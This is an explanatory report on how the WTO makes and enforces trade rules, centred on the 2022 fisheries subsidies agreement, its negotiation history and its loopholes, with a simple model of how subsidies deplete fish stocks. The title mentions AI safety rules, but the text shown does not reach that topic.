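# The WTO as an environmental rule-maker: fisheries subsidies, environmental goods and what they imply for AI safety rules

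## How the World Trade Organization makes and enforces rules

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is an intergovernmental body in Geneva that administers the treaties governing most international trade. It opened on 1 January 1995 as the successor to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty whose updated version still provides the WTO's core rules on goods. Its 166 members account for over 98% of world trade. Most are states, a few are customs territories such as Hong Kong, and the European Union is a member alongside its 27 member states. The members make the rules. The secretariat, which has about 630 staff, supports their meetings and has no power to legislate or prosecute.

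WTO members have tried twice to write rules whose main purpose is environmental. They adopted an agreement on fishing subsidies (the 2022 Agreement) in June 2022, and it entered into force on 15 September 2025. Talks on cutting tariffs on environmental goods, such as solar panels, collapsed in December 2016. Both attempts are relevant to whether a trade body could host rules on the safety of advanced AI.

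### Tariffs and equal treatment

A tariff is a tax on imports. Each WTO member keeps a schedule, a list of products with the tariff it has promised not to exceed on each. This limit is called the bound tariff. A member that charges 4% on a product with a bound tariff of 10% may raise its tariff to 10% at any time, but it may not raise it to 12% without first negotiating with the members whose exports would suffer.

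Each entry in the list is a tariff line with a customs code based on the Harmonized System, a classification that the World Customs Organization maintains and nearly all countries use. Solar panels, for example, have the code 8541.43. The first two digits stand for electrical machinery, the first four for semiconductor devices and similar goods, and all six for photovoltaic cells assembled into modules or panels. Countries share the six digits and may add more to split a category.

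The most-favoured-nation rule, in Article I of the GATT, obliges a member to give every other member the best treatment it gives to any country. A member that cuts its tariff on Vietnamese solar panels to zero must also admit panels from all other members duty-free. The main exceptions are free-trade agreements and preferences for developing countries. The rule complicates environmental negotiations because members that agree to cut tariffs cannot ordinarily limit the cuts to governments that have made the same commitment, so members that stay out of the deal also benefit.

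### Consensus

The WTO's highest body is the Ministerial Conference, which must meet at least every two years. Between meetings, the Conference's powers are exercised by the General Council, which is made up of ambassadors and other delegates in Geneva. The General Council also meets as the Dispute Settlement Body, according to the WTO's outline of its structure. Councils and committees for particular agreements sit below the General Council.

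These bodies decide by consensus. Under the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, the WTO's 1994 founding treaty, this means that a decision passes if no member present at the meeting formally objects. Silence and absence therefore count as consent, and a single objection blocks a proposal. If consensus fails, the treaty allows a vote, with one vote per member and a simple majority for ordinary decisions, but members almost never use this option because few governments want to set a precedent for being outvoted.

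The habit of deciding by consensus has caused serious problems lately. A two-day General Council meeting in October 2026 settled nothing on reform, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. It also failed to revive the moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions, which members had renewed by consensus since 1998 and which has now lapsed. Anything else in the WTO that needs periodic renewal could lapse in the same way. Members seem unlikely to change how they make decisions. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), a chronicle of the reform talks since 2022, records broad agreement that consensus should stay and disagreement on most of the details of reform.

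### Four routes into WTO law

A new commitment can enter WTO law by amendment. Ministers normally decide by consensus to send a text to the members for acceptance, although the founding treaty also allows a two-thirds vote. Once two-thirds of the members have accepted the amendment, it takes effect for them, and it binds each remaining member only when that member accepts it. The 2022 Agreement entered WTO law this way. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol amending the Marrakesh Agreement establishing the World Trade Organization* records that Mali and Oman accepted it on 8 October 2025, about three weeks after it had entered into force for others, and were bound from that day.

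The rules can therefore differ between members. In 2023 two neighbours, Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana, were applying different versions of the WTO's intellectual property agreement because only Côte d'Ivoire had accepted an amendment to it (Trade β Blog, *Is it time for WTO members to rethink how ratifications work?*, 2023). A few provisions change only if every member accepts: the most-favoured-nation rule for goods, the GATT article on tariff schedules and the rules on decision-making itself.

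A plurilateral agreement binds only the members that join it and gives the others neither rights nor duties. One example is the agreement on government procurement, which its parties revised with effect from 2014. Members can add a new plurilateral agreement to WTO law "exclusively by consensus", with no option of a vote, so a government can block an agreement even if it would never be bound by it. Plurilateral agreements are therefore of limited use for getting around a reluctant minority.

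India and others blocked an agreement on investment facilitation at the ministerial conference of February 2024. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) points out that the African, Caribbean and Pacific group says nothing positive about plurilateral agreements, although two-thirds of its members are in the investment agreement. *Members adopt a pathway to bring E‑Commerce Agreement into force* describes a plan for the 66 participants in an agreement on electronic commerce to start applying it among themselves once 45 of them have accepted it, while they continue to seek a place for it in WTO law.

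A third way to make rules is through tariff promises. A member can lower a bound tariff by rewriting its own schedule, and the new ceiling becomes enforceable without a treaty amendment. Several members can do this together, sometimes on the condition that enough others join to cover most of world trade in the products (a critical-mass agreement). This route suits promises about particular goods much better than duties to inspect, report or stop paying a subsidy.

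The last and weakest route is committee guidance. The committee that oversees an agreement can settle how members should report their measures, or how they should read a vague phrase in practice. In 2000, for example, the committee on technical barriers to trade agreed on principles for deciding what counts as an international standard, and WTO judges later relied on them in a dispute over tuna labels. But a committee cannot create a new obligation, and under the founding treaty only the Ministerial Conference and the General Council can adopt formal interpretations, by a three-quarters majority.

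### What counts as a subsidy

The WTO's general subsidy rules for goods are in the Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures (SCM Agreement), part of the WTO's *Multilateral Agreements On Trade In Goods*. The rules apply to a measure only if it involves a financial contribution by a government or public body (or price or income support), confers a benefit, and is specific to an enterprise, an industry or a group of them.

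Suppose a country taxes diesel at 40 cents a litre and refunds the tax to the owners of fishing boats. The owner of a trawler that burns 500,000 litres a year gets back $200,000. The refund is a financial contribution because the government has given up revenue that was otherwise due. If the country taxed nobody's diesel, no revenue would be due and there would be no financial contribution of this kind. According to *4.12 Subsidies (excluding export subsidies)*, a guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), a financial contribution confers a benefit if it leaves the recipient "better off", and the refund leaves the owner better off by the full $200,000.

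The outcome can depend on whether the subsidy is specific. If the law restricts the refund to fishing boats, the subsidy is specific and meets all three tests. If every business in the country can claim it automatically, on neutral criteria set out in law, the subsidy is normally not specific, even though the trawler's owner receives the same sum and has the same reason to keep fishing. A panel may look beyond the law's wording and consider, for instance, whether a few enterprises in fact receive most of the money.

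Mazzotti (2022), in *All That Glitters Is Not Gold(fish)*, cites an estimate that fisheries subsidies worldwide totaled $35.4 billion in 2019, of which fuel subsidies made up 22%, or nearly $8 billion. Third World Network reported that India proposed wording to bring non-specific fuel subsidies for fishing under the new rules. A November 2021 draft contained such a clause, but the final 2022 Agreement left it out and adopted the SCM definition of a subsidy, including the requirement that it be specific. Mazzotti calls this a missed opportunity but is unsure how much it matters in practice, since China is a very large provider of fuel subsidies and most of its payments appear to be specific to fishing anyway.

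The SCM Agreement bans outright only a few kinds of subsidy that meet the three tests. It lets members challenge others for the harm they do to trade.

### Disputes without an appeals court

Only governments can bring a WTO case, and only against other governments. For disputes over fishing subsidies, the 2022 Agreement uses the SCM Agreement's fast procedure for banned subsidies. The two governments first consult each other. If they don't reach a settlement within 30 days, the complaining government can ask the Dispute Settlement Body for a panel, an ad hoc tribunal that normally has three members and is supposed to report within 90 days. The report becomes binding when the Dispute Settlement Body adopts it. If the loser doesn't withdraw the subsidy in time, the winner can get permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. Cases tend to run far beyond these deadlines.

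At these stages the consensus rule is reversed. The WTO sets up the panel, adopts its report and permits retaliation unless every member agrees not to, and the government that stands to gain is unlikely to agree. In general WTO practice, the accused government can still delay the case by refusing the first request for a panel. The United States did this on 24 November 2026, when Brazil requested a panel on additional US duties, including a 25% duty on most Brazilian goods.

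Appointments to the Appellate Body, the WTO's standing court of appeal, follow the usual consensus rule, and one country's objection has been enough to block them. St. James reports in *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement* that the United States has prevented new appointments since 2017, after rulings that it believed exceeded the judges' mandate, including one against its cotton subsidies. An appeal needs three judges. The number fell below three in December 2019, and all seven seats are now empty.

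The WTO's Appellate Body has no judges, but a government that loses before a panel can still appeal to it. While the appeal is pending, the Dispute Settlement Body cannot adopt the panel's report or authorise retaliation. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". The encyclopaedia entry *Appellate Body* gives a WTO count of 32 such appeals by April 2025.

The United States has itself appealed to the Appellate Body that it keeps from functioning. On 30 January 2026, a panel found that bonus tax credits for domestic content under the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 US law that subsidises clean energy, broke three WTO agreements, according to Naidu (2026), in *Into the Void*. The United States announced its appeal at the same February meeting where it blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time, according to Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body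 that it keeps non-functional*. By 24 November, it had blocked them 102 times. The proposal it blocked that day had the support of 132 members, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States replied that the Appellate Body had invented rights and obligations, and recalled a list of 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

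Other members set up a substitute in 2020, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Participants agree to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators drawn from a pool of ten. The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026) reports that Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought the arrangement to 62 members and 60.4% of world trade. China, Japan and the EU take part. The participants listed in Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026), issued in March, do not include the United States, India or Indonesia. The EU (2026) complained in February that Indonesia had turned down repeated invitations and had instead blocked a final ruling on its raw materials policy by appealing to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body.

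So enforcement has become patchy but has not disappeared. Arbitrators decided a dispute between the EU and Colombia over frozen fries under the MPIA, and Colombia later told members that it had corrected the faults the arbitrators had found. The full procedure can also still be completed, as the news item *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US* shows for a dispute over olives. Panels still rely on the Appellate Body's old rulings, according to *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, from the Canadian research institute IISD. In practice, enforcement of a new environmental rule would depend on who the parties to the dispute are. A fisheries case between the EU and China would have a working appeal. If India or the United States lost such a case, it could keep the ruling from ever becoming binding, unless it had agreed beforehand not to.

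### Limiting environmental measures and writing environmental rules

The preamble to the WTO's founding treaty names environmental protection among its aims, but for most of its history the organization dealt with the subject through complaints between governments. One government adopts an environmental measure, another loses exports, and a panel decides whether the measure is fair. A current example is Indonesia's case over EU limits on biofuel from palm oil, which the EU links to deforestation. The EU (2026) maintained in April that it had changed its rules to comply, while Indonesia was seeking permission to retaliate. In such disputes, the environmental goal comes from national law, and the WTO limits how a government may pursue it.

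Writing environmental rules is a different job, in which members themselves agree on what governments must do, or stop doing, for the sake of the environment. They took on this job with fishing subsidies and environmental goods. A government that challenges a fishing subsidy under the 2022 Agreement has to show that the subsidy supported fishing by a vessel, of a stock or in waters covered by the ban, but not that its own trade has suffered. Mazzotti regards this as the first time the WTO has put the environment ahead of trade.

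## Why fishing subsidies reached the WTO, and the negotiations from 2001 to 2022

### How a subsidy can leave fewer fish

A subsidised trawler takes fish that other boats would have caught, or that would have bred. Public money may help a shoe factory undercut its foreign rivals, but the factory doesn't use up anything they need to make shoes.

Economists usually explain this with a model that the economist H. Scott Gordon and the biologist Milner Schaefer developed in the 1950s. It describes an open-access fishery, where anyone with a boat may fish. As long as boats earn more than they cost to run, new ones enter, and each new boat leaves fewer fish for the others. Entry stops when revenue equals cost. If a government then pays part of the cost, fishing becomes profitable again, more boats enter, and the stock shrinks until the profit is gone.

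In a simple model, a fish stock would weigh 100,000 tonnes if nobody fished it. It grows each year by rX(1 − X/K) tonnes, where X is the present stock, K is the unfished stock and r is 0.4. Each boat catches 0.1% of the stock a year and costs $100,000 a year to run, including a normal return for its owner. Fish sell for $2,000 a tonne, so a boat breaks even on 50 tonnes a year, which it catches when the stock is 50,000 tonnes. A stock of that size grows by 10,000 tonnes a year, enough for 200 boats to break even.

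If the government refunds $40,000 of each boat's yearly fuel bill, a boat breaks even on a catch of 30 tonnes. Boats then keep entering until the stock has fallen to 30,000 tonnes.

| | No subsidy | Subsidy of $40,000 a boat |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost to each owner | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| Catch per boat | 50 tonnes | 30 tonnes |
| Boats | 200 | 280 |
| Fish stock | 50,000 tonnes | 30,000 tonnes |
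| Total yearly catch | 10,000 tonnes | 8,400 tonnes |
| Yearly cost to taxpayers | $0 | $11.2 million |

Taxpayers spend $11.2 million a year and get 1,600 fewer tonnes of fish, and the owners are no better off. (In a lightly fished stock, the subsidy could raise the yearly catch, but it would still leave fewer fish in the water.) If two countries share the stock and only one pays the subsidy, the other loses its fleet, because an unsubsidised boat that catches 30 tonnes earns $60,000 but costs $100,000 to run.

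The model leaves out fisheries management. Where a government limits the total catch and enforces the limit, a fuel refund may enrich boat owners without increasing the catch. But owners of a large fleet have a strong incentive to lobby for a higher limit, and limits are hard to enforce when several countries fish the same stock. The OECD is a research and policy organisation whose members are mostly rich countries. Its *Government support for fisheries should be redirected to make the sector more resilient* (2025) estimates that, without effective management, nearly two-thirds of the support in 41 countries and territories risks encouraging overfishing and illegal fishing.

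### How large the subsidies are

*Updated estimates and analysis of global fisheries subsidies* (Mallory, Sumaila and colleagues, 2019) estimated that fisheries subsidies totalled $35.4 billion in 2018, the figure Mazzotti cites. It classed $22.2 billion of this, or 63%, as capacity-enhancing, meaning that it helps fleets catch more by paying for things like boats, fuel and ports. China, the EU, the United States, South Korea and Japan provided 58% of the total. More than 80% went to large-scale fleets, according to *The Global Fisheries Subsidies Divide Between Small- and Large-Scale Fisheries*.

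Part of the total is modelled. A companion paper, *A global dataset on subsidies to the fisheries sector* (Sumaila, Skerritt and colleagues, 2019), describes how the team searched for 13 types of subsidy in 152 maritime countries. If a country evidently paid a subsidy but published no amount, the team usually filled the gap with an average from countries at a similar level of development. For example, if those countries spent an average of 2% of the value of their catch on boat building, a country that landed $500 million of fish would get an estimate of $10 million. If the team found no recent evidence of a subsidy that an earlier study had recorded, it assumed that the subsidy still existed. The figures for individual countries therefore deserve more caution than the rough size of the total.

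The OECD's *Government support to fisheries in recent years* gives a much lower figure, $10.7 billion a year in 2020–22. It covers 41 countries and territories with 69% of the world's marine catch, and it relies on what governments report or publish. Only 12 of the 41 report any support for fuel, so the low figure partly reflects missing data. *The costs of subsidies and externalities of economic activities driving nature decline* cites a higher estimate by Koplow and Steenblik, $55 billion for 2023. In *Revisiting Global Fisheries Subsidies* (2026), Schuhbauer, Bari and colleagues are updating the 2018 estimate with new data from more than 35 of the largest subsidisers.

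Much of the money supports fishing outside a country's own waters. *The role and impact of harmful fisheries subsidies* (Sumaila, 2026) divides the harmful subsidies of ten large providers by where their fleets fished in 2018. About 35% went to fishing in other countries' waters and 5% to fishing on the high seas. The share for foreign waters was 50% for China and 4% for the United States. The calculation for China assigns about $440 to every tonne caught, regardless of location, so it would miss any extra support for distant-water fishing.

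### Why the ordinary subsidy rules miss the harm

Under the SCM Agreement, a government that objects to another's fuel refund normally has to show harm to its own trade, such as undercut prices or lost sales. In the example above, the country without subsidies loses its whole fleet but might still struggle to win a case, because it no longer has a catch for rivals to undercut. The total catch has also fallen, so fish prices are more likely to rise than drop.

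Eight governments made the legal argument in *The Doha Mandate to Address Fisheries Subsidies* (2002), a submission to the WTO's negotiating group on rules. They pointed out that a subsidy in one country typically leaves other countries able to produce the same good, but a fishing subsidy can deprive them of the fish. Everyone who fishes a depleted stock loses, including those who never compete with the subsidised boats for customers. They also argued that fish products are so varied that market harm is hard to prove. Guglya, in *Could the WTO Save the Oceans?*, suggests that these difficulties may explain why no government had ever challenged a fishing subsidy before a WTO panel.

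Guglya thinks the main attraction of the WTO was its dispute system, which was then strong. Other organisations knew far more about fish, but they had no comparable way to make a government stop paying a subsidy.

Several governments thought this was the wrong job for a trade body. Mathew's *Fishing for subsidies* compiles their early positions. Japan, a heavy subsidiser, wanted the WTO to deal only with trade distortions and leave conservation to regional fisheries bodies and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. South Korea said nobody had established that subsidies, rather than poor management, were depleting fish stocks. A group of small coastal states, including Fiji and the Maldives, feared that new rules would cover the fees foreign fleets pay to fish in their waters, which are an important source of public revenue for some of them.

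A firm catch limit does weaken the link between subsidies and overfishing, so Japan and South Korea were partly right. But their point is a poor argument for leaving subsidies alone where limits are weak or absent, and a country that shares a fish stock cannot fix its neighbour's management by itself.

### From Doha to the 2007 draft

The governments that wanted new rules called themselves the "Friends of Fish". *Fisheries Subsidies Intro*, from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), dates their campaign to 1998. The membership shifted, but regular members included Iceland, New Zealand, Chile, Peru and the United States. The group got fishing subsidies onto a draft agenda for the 1999 Seattle ministerial conference, but the conference collapsed for other reasons.

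Two years later, in Doha, ministers opened a broad round of trade talks that included fisheries subsidies. Their instruction, quoted on the US government page *Fish Subsidies* (USTR), was to "clarify and improve WTO disciplines on fisheries subsidies" while taking account of the sector's importance to developing countries. It did not mention overfishing or call for a ban, so opponents could argue, as South Korea did, that the talks had no environmental purpose.

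In 2003 the United States proposed an outright ban on subsidies that directly promote overcapacity or overfishing. A second group would be presumed harmful unless the paying government could prove otherwise, so the complaining government would not have to prove damage, which is hard to do. China welcomed this approach as a concept. The EU offered to ban payments for fleet renewal, which it was phasing out itself, but wanted to keep payments for scrapping boats and improving safety.

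At the Hong Kong conference in December 2005, ministers called for a ban on certain subsidies that contribute to overcapacity and overfishing. *The WTO Agreement on Fisheries Subsides* (Lee and Reinert, 2026) cites scholars who consider this the first time WTO members promised to limit subsidies explicitly because of environmental harm. The ministers also promised special and differential treatment, meaning exemptions, longer deadlines and help for developing countries. Members spent much of the next 17 years arguing about how far those exemptions should go.

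The chair of the rules group turned the mandate into a legal text in November 2007. It banned eight categories of subsidy, with general exceptions and a separate list of exceptions for developing countries. It also banned any subsidy it covered that benefited fishing of stocks in an "unequivocally overfished" condition, an idea kept in the 2022 Agreement.

Members did not adopt the draft. Fish was one item in a package with farming, industrial tariffs and much else, and the fish talks stalled along with the rest of the Doha Round. According to the conservation group WWF, a later chair, Dennis Francis of Trinidad and Tobago, called the decline of fish stocks a crisis for all humankind and reported nearly universal calls for WTO action. Members still could not agree on a text. At the ministerial conference of December 2011, nine governments urged the others to join in "recommencing our work",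 in a statement published by the Norwegian government as *Fisheries Subsidies Ministerial statement*.

### A deadline from the United Nations

The talks revived because of the Sustainable Development Goals, which the members of the United Nations adopted in September 2015. Most of the targets under these goals were set for 2030, but target 14.6 called on governments to act on fishing subsidies by 2020. They were to prohibit certain subsidies that contribute to overcapacity and overfishing, eliminate subsidies that contribute to illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing, and introduce no new ones. The target was not enforceable, but it gave WTO negotiators a deadline and added IUU fishing to their task.

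It did not help at first. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the WTO's Nairobi conference that December left fishing subsidies out of its package because members had other priorities. Negotiations picked up in late 2016, but ministers in Buenos Aires in December 2017 could agree only to keep talking. Their decision, reprinted in Kanth (2022) in *Trade*, aimed for an agreement by the 2019 ministerial conference. That conference slipped to June 2020, the pandemic then delayed it twice more, and the UN deadline passed without a deal.

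Meanwhile, according to Guglya, members had debated three ways to ban overcapacity subsidies: a list of banned subsidies, a test of each subsidy's effect on fish, and a spending cap for each country. The chair's 2021 drafts combined elements of these. They listed nine types of subsidy, including support for building boats and buying fuel, but let a government keep a listed subsidy if it could show that it had measures to maintain the stock at a biologically sustainable level. Developing countries would get exemptions for poor and small-scale fishers, though some of these would expire, and countries with a large share of the world's catch might not qualify.

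### The last nights in Geneva

Ministers finally met in Geneva on 12 June 2022. They were due to finish on 15 June but continued into the early hours of 17 June, as Mongabay's *WTO finally nets deal curbing fisheries subsidies but tables key bits for later* (2022) reports. They also had to negotiate over vaccine patents and food security, which left less time for fisheries. IISD's *A Global Deal to Tackle Harmful Fisheries Subsidies* gives an account from Alice Tipping, who led the institute's work on the subject and waited outside the meeting rooms. In her account, the fisheries group met early in the week, then nothing happened until Wednesday, when it met again without progress. By Thursday night there was a proposal, but nobody could be sure until the very end that every member would accept it.

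Under that proposal, members kept the bans on subsidies for IUU fishing and for fishing overfished stocks. They dropped the general ban on subsidies that contribute to overcapacity and overfishing, except in parts of the high seas that no regional fisheries body manages. In return, they added the termination clause, under which the whole agreement lapses after four years in force unless members adopt comprehensive rules or decide to keep it. They also dropped India's clause on non-specific fuel subsidies.

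The general ban failed mainly over the exemptions for developing countries. India wanted 25 years to adjust. According to Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, India argued that it gave a fisher family barely $15 a year while some rich countries gave as much as $75,000. Other members refused, and India and some other developing countries then got the chapter on the ban removed. Critics quoted in Health Policy Watch's *WTO Agrees on Limited IP Waiver for COVID-19 Vaccines and Package to Reduce Harmful Fishing Subsidies* said India also wanted to protect its industrial fleet.

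India had good reason to complain about unequal support, even if it chose an extreme comparison. The OECD found that its members spent an average of $5,722 per fisher a year in 2020–22, about twenty times the $283 spent by the non-members it studied. A rule that froze this gap would have been hard for India to accept. But fish stocks depend on the total amount of fishing, and a large country that spends little per fisher can still build a fleet that catches too much.

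### A rescue or a reprieve for the big fleets

Supporters thought the agreement had rescued the negotiations. Negotiators had tried hard to get the full package, Tipping said, "but the politics wouldn't bear it." The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, argued that an immediate agreement was better than more years of talks, according to Al-Monitor's *WTO strikes landmark deals package after marathon talks* (2022). After 2007 and the missed deadline of 2020, there was little reason to think another delay would produce a stronger text.

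Critics said the deal spared the governments that pay the most in subsidies. In PINA's *Global Trade Agreement on Fisheries subsidies protects big fishing fleets* (2022), Adam Wolfenden of the Pacific Network on Globalisation, a campaign group, said it placed heavy burdens on developing countries while "allowing the big fleets to continue being subsidised". Kanth reported that several members considered the deal "toothless", and noted that the EU had secured an exemption for payments between governments for access to fishing grounds. The high-seas ban will probably change little, because only a small part of the world's catch comes from the high seas, according to research cited by Lee and Reinert.

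As critics say, the deal left out most of the $22.2 billion in capacity-enhancing subsidies, which fell under the article that members dropped. Developing countries helped the largest subsidisers escape that article's limits by leading the resistance in the final days. Removing the article freed rich and poor governments alike, as Ranja Sengupta of the Third World Network conceded in Down To Earth's *Developing nations have some wins at the Ministerial Conference but developed nations benefit most*.

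It is also unclear how much the missing article would have limited the big subsidisers, because they could have kept their subsidies by showing that they managed their stocks well. Rich countries would have found this easier. The non-members in the OECD study spent only 15% as much as members did on managing and policing fisheries per ton of fleet capacity. China, the largest subsidiser in both the OECD's figures and the 2018 estimate, is one of those non-members and had cut this spending, so it would probably have had more trouble meeting the test than Japan or the United States.

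## What the 2022 Agreement prohibits and who decides that a rule is broken

Ministers dropped the general ban on overcapacity subsidies, leaving a treaty of twelve articles. It contains narrower bans on subsidies for illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing, for fishing overfished stocks and for fishing in parts of the high seas.

Under the 2022 Agreement, a government must stop subsidising a fisher once a responsible authority finds that the fishing was illegal. That authority can be the coastal state whose waters the vessel fished in, the state whose flag it flies, or a regional fisheries body. The coastal state or the regional body also decides whether a stock is overfished. The WTO does not inspect boats or count fish, and the Agreement did not change that.

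### Which subsidies the rules cover

The treaty text, reproduced in a November 2022 document of the Council of the European Union, covers specific subsidies for catching wild fish at sea and for related work there, such as processing the catch or delivering fuel and crew. The rules therefore apply to a subsidy for a factory ship but not to one for an onshore cannery. They also exclude fish farming and inland fishing. "Fish" means all living marine resources, which include plants, mammals and reptiles, according to *The WTO Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies* (Irschlinger and Tipping, 2023).

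Payments from one government to another for access to fishing grounds do not count as subsidies. Suppose a country pays its neighbour $10 million a year so that its fleet can fish there, and recovers only $2 million from the boat owners. The $10 million is exempt, but the text does not mention the $8 million that the owners save, so another member could argue that this saving is a subsidy. In a statement on the website of its Permanent Mission to the UN, India objected to special treatment for such unrecovered fees. MFAT's *World Trade Organization Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies National Interest Analysis* (2023), a review by New Zealand's foreign ministry, defends the exemption, noting that access agreements contribute significantly to Pacific economies.

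| Article | Banned subsidy | What triggers the ban | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Support for a vessel or operator engaged in IUU fishing, or helping it at sea | A final finding by a coastal state, flag state or regional fisheries body | None while the sanction or listing lasts |
| 4 | Support for fishing an overfished stock | Recognition by the coastal state or a regional fisheries body | Measures to rebuild the stock |
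| 5 | Support for fishing on the high seas outside any regional body's competence | The location and the species | Disaster relief |

During the talks, members disagreed about who should decide that a vessel had fished illegally and what role the WTO's dispute system should play in enforcing the subsidy ban. IISD noted at the time that the WTO could not become a fisheries management organisation. MFAT explains that the authorities members chose already had the power under the law of the sea to decide whether fishing was illegal. The main treaty, the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), gives a coastal state control over fishing in its exclusive economic zone (EEZ), which extends up to 200 nautical miles from its shore, and makes each flag state responsible for its own vessels.

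### From an illegal catch to a lost subsidy

Illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing includes fishing in another country's waters without permission, failing to report a catch, and breaking a regional body's rules. Irschlinger and Tipping cite an estimate that it causes economic losses of up to $50 billion a year.

Suppose a fishing vessel called the *Grey Petrel* flies the flag of Country B and belongs to a company in Country C. Country C refunds the company $300,000 of the ship's fuel tax every year. All three countries in the case, A, B and C, have accepted the Agreement. On 1 March, a patrol boat from Country A catches the ship fishing without a licence in A's EEZ and takes it into port.

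A notifies B that it has detained the ship and cites the facts and laws it relies on. If A knows that C subsidises the ship, it also notifies C. Before A decides the case, it must give both governments a chance to exchange relevant information. A may choose the method and the deadline, so it might allow 30 days for written replies. B could use that time to send satellite data suggesting that the ship was outside A's waters.

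On 1 June, A makes its final finding that the ship fished illegally, which is an affirmative determination under the Agreement. A fines the company and bars the ship from its waters for 18 months. It tells B and C about the finding and the sanctions, and reports the finding to the WTO's Committee on Fisheries Subsidies.

C must now stop the refund. It sets the length of the ban based on the nature, gravity and repetition of the offence, but the ban must last at least as long as A's sanction, which here is 18 months. An 18-month ban costs the company $450,000. C then tells the committee what it has done.

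If A had given no notice or refused to exchange information, its fine would still be valid, but C would not have to stop the refund. These conditions apply only to findings by coastal states, so B could have investigated its own ship and triggered the ban without meeting them.

It also matters whether A's finding names the ship, the company or both. The Agreement defines an operator as the owner of a vessel or anyone else who directs or controls it. If the finding names the company, C has to stop subsidising all of the company's fishing at sea, including by its other ships. If the finding names only the *Grey Petrel*, the company can apparently keep its refunds for the rest of its fleet. Selling the ship does not lift the ban on a company that the finding names, because the ban covers whoever was the operator at the time of the offence. *Reeling Towards Termination* (2025), from the South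 Centre, a research body that developing countries set up, lists the definition of an operator among the questions the Agreement leaves unresolved.

### A regional case against 25 Indonesian vessels

A regional fisheries body makes its finding by putting a vessel on its IUU list. PINA's *25 Indonesian vessels face possible WCPFC IUU listing* (2026) describes a current case at the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission. Australia nominated the vessels on 15 July 2026, alleging, among other things, that some had fished in Australian waters without permission. It notified Indonesia, and the commission's secretariat sent the evidence to members on 30 July. Indonesia supplied more information in September. A committee reviewed both countries' evidence, including details of Indonesia's own investigations, and put all 25 vessels on a provisional list. The full commission was considering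 that list in early December.

Only a final listing triggers the subsidy ban. Even then, WTO law would not oblige Indonesia to end any subsidies to the vessels, because Indonesia had still not accepted the Agreement in September, according to SeafoodSource's *WTO talks to recommence as US, Indonesia, India oppose current fish subsidies*. Any other government that subsidised the vessels would have to stop if it had accepted the Agreement.

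### How an illegal fisher can keep its subsidy

The IUU ban depends on someone finding that IUU fishing has occurred, but a footnote to Article 3 states that members have no obligation to start an investigation or reach a conclusion. Soule and McDaniel (2023), in *Laudable Agreement to End Fisheries Subsidies Has Big Loopholes*, warned that governments could circumvent the text. The South Centre, drawing on their work, lists this footnote among the text's weaknesses.

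A coastal state has good reason to pursue foreign poachers but less reason to pursue its own boats in its own waters, where it may also be the flag state and the subsidiser. Unless a regional body has authority over the fishery, a government in that position can protect its subsidy by not investigating. Other governments may want to investigate but lack the means. The South Centre fears that, with weak monitoring in developing countries, small-scale fishers will be caught while industrial fleets are left freer.

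Port officials may be the first to see a suspicious catch, but they cannot trigger the subsidy ban. A port state with clear grounds to believe that a vessel fished illegally can inform the subsidising government, which must give the information "due regard" and then do whatever it considers appropriate.

A subsidy ban must last at least as long as the sanction or the regional listing, whichever is longer, so the South Centre is slightly too harsh when it also complains that there are no minimum standards for how long a subsidy must stop. But a light sanction means a short minimum. If Country A had only fined the *Grey Petrel*'s owner, and the owner had paid the next day, C could have restored the refund almost immediately, provided it had considered how serious the offence was.

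Changing a ship's flag does not cancel a ban. If the *Grey Petrel* moved to a new registry, C would still be responsible for the refund, and A's finding would still count. But an owner who plans ahead can register a ship in a country that rarely investigates, or in one outside the WTO, whose findings as a flag state have no effect under the Agreement. Article 5 requires members only to "take special care and exercise due restraint" when they subsidise ships under other flags. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Fisheries Subsidies Agreement* (2025), a fact sheet from an American non-profit, notes that ships often change flag to evade fisheries laws, and that the Agreement does not specify what restraint requires.

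Pew Charitable Trusts still expects Article 3 to encourage governments and regional bodies to improve their monitoring. Very few WTO members had such a rule before. Pew's expectation is plausible for countries whose waters attract foreign fleets, since they can now penalise owners their courts can't reach. There is little evidence yet. The WTO's *Members review 34 notifications, share experiences at Fisheries Subsidies Committee* (2026) reports that the committee, at its first review in October 2026, examined lists of offending vessels and operators from eleven members, including Switzerland, which is landlocked.

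### When a stock counts as overfished

Article 4 could affect a large share of the world's fishing. Pew Charitable Trusts cites an estimate by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization that about 38% of fish stocks were fished beyond sustainable levels in 2021. But a stock counts as overfished under the Agreement only if the coastal state or the relevant regional body recognises it as such, based on the best scientific evidence available to it. The Agreement does not specify how small a stock must be to qualify.

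In the earlier example of a subsidised fishery, a stock that produced its largest sustainable catch (the maximum sustainable yield) at 50,000 tonnes shrank to 30,000 tonnes. A government that sets the threshold at 50,000 tonnes would recognise this stock as overfished, but one that sets it at 20,000 tonnes would not, and the subsidy could continue indefinitely.

Even with the stricter line, the ban starts late. Suppose the 280 subsidised boats begin fishing when the stock weighs 50,000 tonnes. They catch 14,000 tonnes a year, but the stock grows by only 10,000. The boats are already overfishing, yet the subsidy is legal because the stock has not fallen below the line. The South Centre considers this a loophole, and Mazzotti warns that official findings may come too late to protect fish in the long term.

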